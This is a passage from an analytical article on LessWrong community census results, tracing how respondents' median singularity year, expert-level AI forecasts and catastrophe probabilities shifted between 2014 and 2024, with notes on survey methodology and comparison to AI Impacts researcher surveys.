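The 2024 survey asked for the probability of a catastrophe instead of the probability of avoiding one, so the survival figures in that column are 100 minus the published ones. Screwtape did not open the 2022 survey until 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and about ten months before the 2023 survey.

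Screwtape opened another survey in December 2025 and closed it in January 2026. The plan was to publish an analysis later that month, but by June the forum's index still listed no results. According to the *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape copied the 2024 questions and made some changes, such as removing the questions about the use of language models. None of the listed changes affects the questions about the singularity or catastrophe, so the survey probably included them.

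### Finding respondents

In the *2022 Survey Results* (2023), Screwtape blamed the low turnout mainly on the loss of the annual habit, but thought the organiser's fame might matter too. Screwtape estimated from karma that Alexander was about eight times as well known as Elo, who had announced the 2016 survey, and forty times as well known as Screwtape. But Elo's survey had drawn twice as many people as Alexander's last one, which Screwtape attributed to people reposting it around the diaspora. Screwtape deliberately advertised the 2022 survey only on LessWrong, to reach people who used the site itself rather than rationalists on Twitter or Tumblr. Of the 186 responses, 172 arrived in the first week.

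The next year Screwtape tested the advertising by asking various groups to announce the survey on different days in December and tracking the daily number of responses. Two podcasts, *The Bayesian Conspiracy* and *The Mindkiller*, mentioned it on 11 December, and LessWrong put a banner on its front page on 28 December. The podcasts produced a taller spike, but the banner's effect lasted longer, and the podcasts and banner brought in roughly the same number of people. No other announcement made a visible difference. Screwtape noted that the podcasts had the advantage of coming first, since anyone who would have responded to either had already taken the survey by the time the banner went up.

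Respondents gave a rather different account of where they had found the link. They mentioned LessWrong 413 times, the chat service Discord 91 times, and *The Bayesian Conspiracy* only 16 times. Perhaps many listeners went to LessWrong to look for the form and then named the site as their source. The daily counts can't show whether people who found the survey through different sources gave different answers about AI, and Screwtape published no such breakdown.

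Screwtape hoped for more than a thousand responses in 2024, but had a busy December and promoted the survey less, and turnout fell by half.

### The earlier singularity

The median predicted year was 2090 in 2014, 2080 in 2016 and 2043 in 2022, and it has stayed close to 2043 since. The 2022 median is based on only 135 answers and has a margin of error of about four years, so chance can't explain the drop since 2016, though it could easily explain the difference between 2043 and 2040. In 2016 the typical respondent expected to wait 64 years. By December 2023 the wait was about 16 years, and a year later it was about 15, only because a year had passed.

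Screwtape's chart of the old and new data shows that the 2022 median was earlier than the 2016 lower quartile, and the 2022 upper quartile was earlier than the 2016 median. Screwtape also noticed that the upper quartile had been exactly 2150 for five surveys in a row, and checked some of the old write-ups in case the calculation was wrong. The five must be those from 2011 to 2016, so the 2016 upper quartile, which JD's write-up left out, was also 2150. The data are probably correct, since respondents tend to choose round numbers like 2150, as they do with 80% on the survival question.

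Changes in wording can't explain the drop either. Screwtape found that the text stayed basically the same from year to year, apart from the advice on when to leave the answer blank, and the 2016 form already told people to assume that the singularity would occur. People also seem about as willing to name a year as they were before. In 2022, 84 people named a year for the singularity for every 100 who answered the question about catastrophe. The figure was 81 in 2023 and 85 in 2024, almost the same as in 2014 and 2016.

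Screwtape changed the advice on blanks in 2024. In the comments on the *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024), a reader pointed out that a blank could come from someone who thought a singularity very unlikely or from someone who was bored. Screwtape first considered checking whether people had answered the questions on either side, then decided to have sceptics enter something that wasn't a number, such as "N/A". The reader suggested a huge number instead, but Screwtape worried that somebody might really mean it, since one person had answered 1,000,000 in 2022. The new instruction should make it possible to count the sceptics, but Screwtape hasn't published a count.

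A change in who takes the survey could explain part of the drop. Screwtape suspected that the small 2022 survey had mostly reached people especially keen on LessWrong. That year, 40% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, about ten percentage points more than in 2016. In 2011, the more attached members expected an earlier singularity, so a keener sample should give earlier dates.

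But a ten-point rise in the share of keen readers is too small to explain the shift to earlier dates by itself. Fewer than a quarter of the 2016 respondents gave a year as early as 2043. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but in every hundred respondents ten keen readers replaced ten casual ones. Even if all the keen readers gave early dates and all the casual ones had given late dates, the share of early dates would still be under 35%, compared with about 50% in the 2022 survey.

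The 2024 results also suggest that the median singularity year isn't very sensitive to how many regulars take part. About 52% of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier survey, compared with 31% in 2023, but the median was 2040 both times. In the *2022 Survey Results*, regular meetup attendance had almost no correlation with the singularity year (−0.068), though a few enormous answers could have hidden a relationship.

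A shift in what draws people to the forum is harder to rule out. Posts about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) had become so common on LessWrong that the site's staff used the 2023 survey to ask whether this had been good for the world. The median answer was 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2024, 53% of those who answered considered themselves at least "sorta" part of the AI alignment community. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to read such a forum, while those tired of the subject have a reason to leave.

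Screwtape thought the drop was probably caused by progress in AI, from the game-playing program AlphaZero in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022. This is plausible, but the gap in the surveys covers that whole period, so the answers can't show whether people's views changed gradually or mostly in the two months after ChatGPT appeared.

Screwtape was also bothered that the quartiles weren't getting closer together, as predictions of a date ideally should when the date approaches. They were 25 years apart in 2022 and 28 in 2024, though they had been 90 years apart in 2014. The small recent increase could be chance. And the quartiles measure disagreement between people, which may persist as long as they read the same evidence differently. Even one person's uncertainty needn't shrink: someone who thinks the singularity has a 4% chance of happening in any given year, if it hasn't happened yet, will be just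 as unsure about the remaining wait in ten years as they are today.

### Expert-level AI

In 2023 Screwtape added a separate question about the year by which AI would be able to do the "intellectual tasks" that human experts do now. The median of the 425 answers was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035. Thirty-one people gave 2023 or an earlier year, and Screwtape admitted that they had a point, because the question doesn't specify how many of these tasks AI has to do. Excluding their answers raised the lower quartile to 2027 and didn't change the median. The typical respondent expected expert-level AI about ten years before the singularity. The results for 2024 don't include this question.

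The median respondent to the same survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public before the end of 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025. One miss at 60% is only slight evidence that respondents expect progress too soon. The forecast also depended on what OpenAI would call its models, as a reader pointed out when Screwtape was drafting a similar question for the next survey.

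### The probability of catastrophe

The median probability that respondents gave humanity of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe was 80% in every survey through 2016. Since then it has been 70%, 65% and 70%. The mean fell further, from 76.3% in 2016 to 59.2% in 2022, because the pessimists had become much more pessimistic. A quarter of respondents gave a probability of 55% or less in 2012, compared with 30% or less in 2022.

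Screwtape wanted to keep this question the same every year to see how the answers changed as the deadline approached. If the yearly risk were constant, an answer of 80% in 2009 should have risen to about 83% by the end of 2023, but the answers fell. Mistakes in entering percentages can't explain the fall, because only three people used the wrong format in 2022, which would lower the mean by little more than one percentage point.

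The reversed label is another possible source of error. Screwtape corrected it in 2024, at first wording the new question as the probability that humanity would "NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe". A reader asked for a version without the two negations. Screwtape was reluctant to change historical questions but agreed to try asking for the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 90% of humanity before 2100. The median answer was 30%, with quartiles of 10% and 65%.

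The corrected label gives a rough test of how much the old one had distorted the answers. Respondents who meant an 80% chance of survival but wrote 20 would have lowered the earlier averages, so the correction should raise the average. It rose by 3.7 points, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. If one respondent in twenty had made that mistake before, the correction would have added three points. The old label may therefore have made the 2023 answers look slightly too gloomy, but it can't explain the drop since 2016, because the earlier surveys had the same problem.

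The results for 2022, 2023 and 2024 include no votes on the most likely disaster, so Screwtape seems to have dropped that question. They also include no direct question about the probability of an AI catastrophe. AI may explain the extra pessimism, since respondents also gave earlier dates for the singularity, but the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which both came after 2016, may also have contributed. The old disaster question would have helped a little by showing whether AI had overtaken engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

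AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer in its *2022 AI expert survey results* was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. LessWrong's old disaster vote did not produce a probability.

### AI researchers and a quick poll

The researchers' forecasts have also become earlier, but by much less. AI Impacts asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Their date therefore moved 14 years earlier, while LessWrong's median moved about 40 years earlier over the same period.

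Nearly all of the change in the researchers' forecasts came between the last two surveys. AI Impacts published the 2022 results in August of that year, before ChatGPT's release. If the forecasts of LessWrong's readers had changed as the researchers' did, their median would still have been around 2080 in the summer of 2022, but the readers may well have changed their minds sooner.

The two series measure different things. Machines could do every task better than people without transforming the world at once, and many researchers expect a delay. In 2022 the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machine intelligence would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching that point. These researchers might therefore date the singularity decades later than 2060. AI Impacts also asks each researcher for several dates or probabilities and combines them into one forecast,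 whereas the LessWrong figure is the median of single-year answers. The respondents differ too, since AI Impacts surveys people who publish research on AI and LessWrong surveys readers of a forum where many already worry about it.

A quick poll on LessWrong gave medians of 2030 for AGI, meaning AI at the level of human experts, and 2040 for the singularity. The 2023 survey gave the same two years. The match is only weak confirmation, because some people may have answered both. A poll that takes a few seconds can also attract readers who wouldn't fill in a hundred-question form. Only the poll's 2040 date is comparable with the survey's singularity question, since the 2030 date is for AGI.
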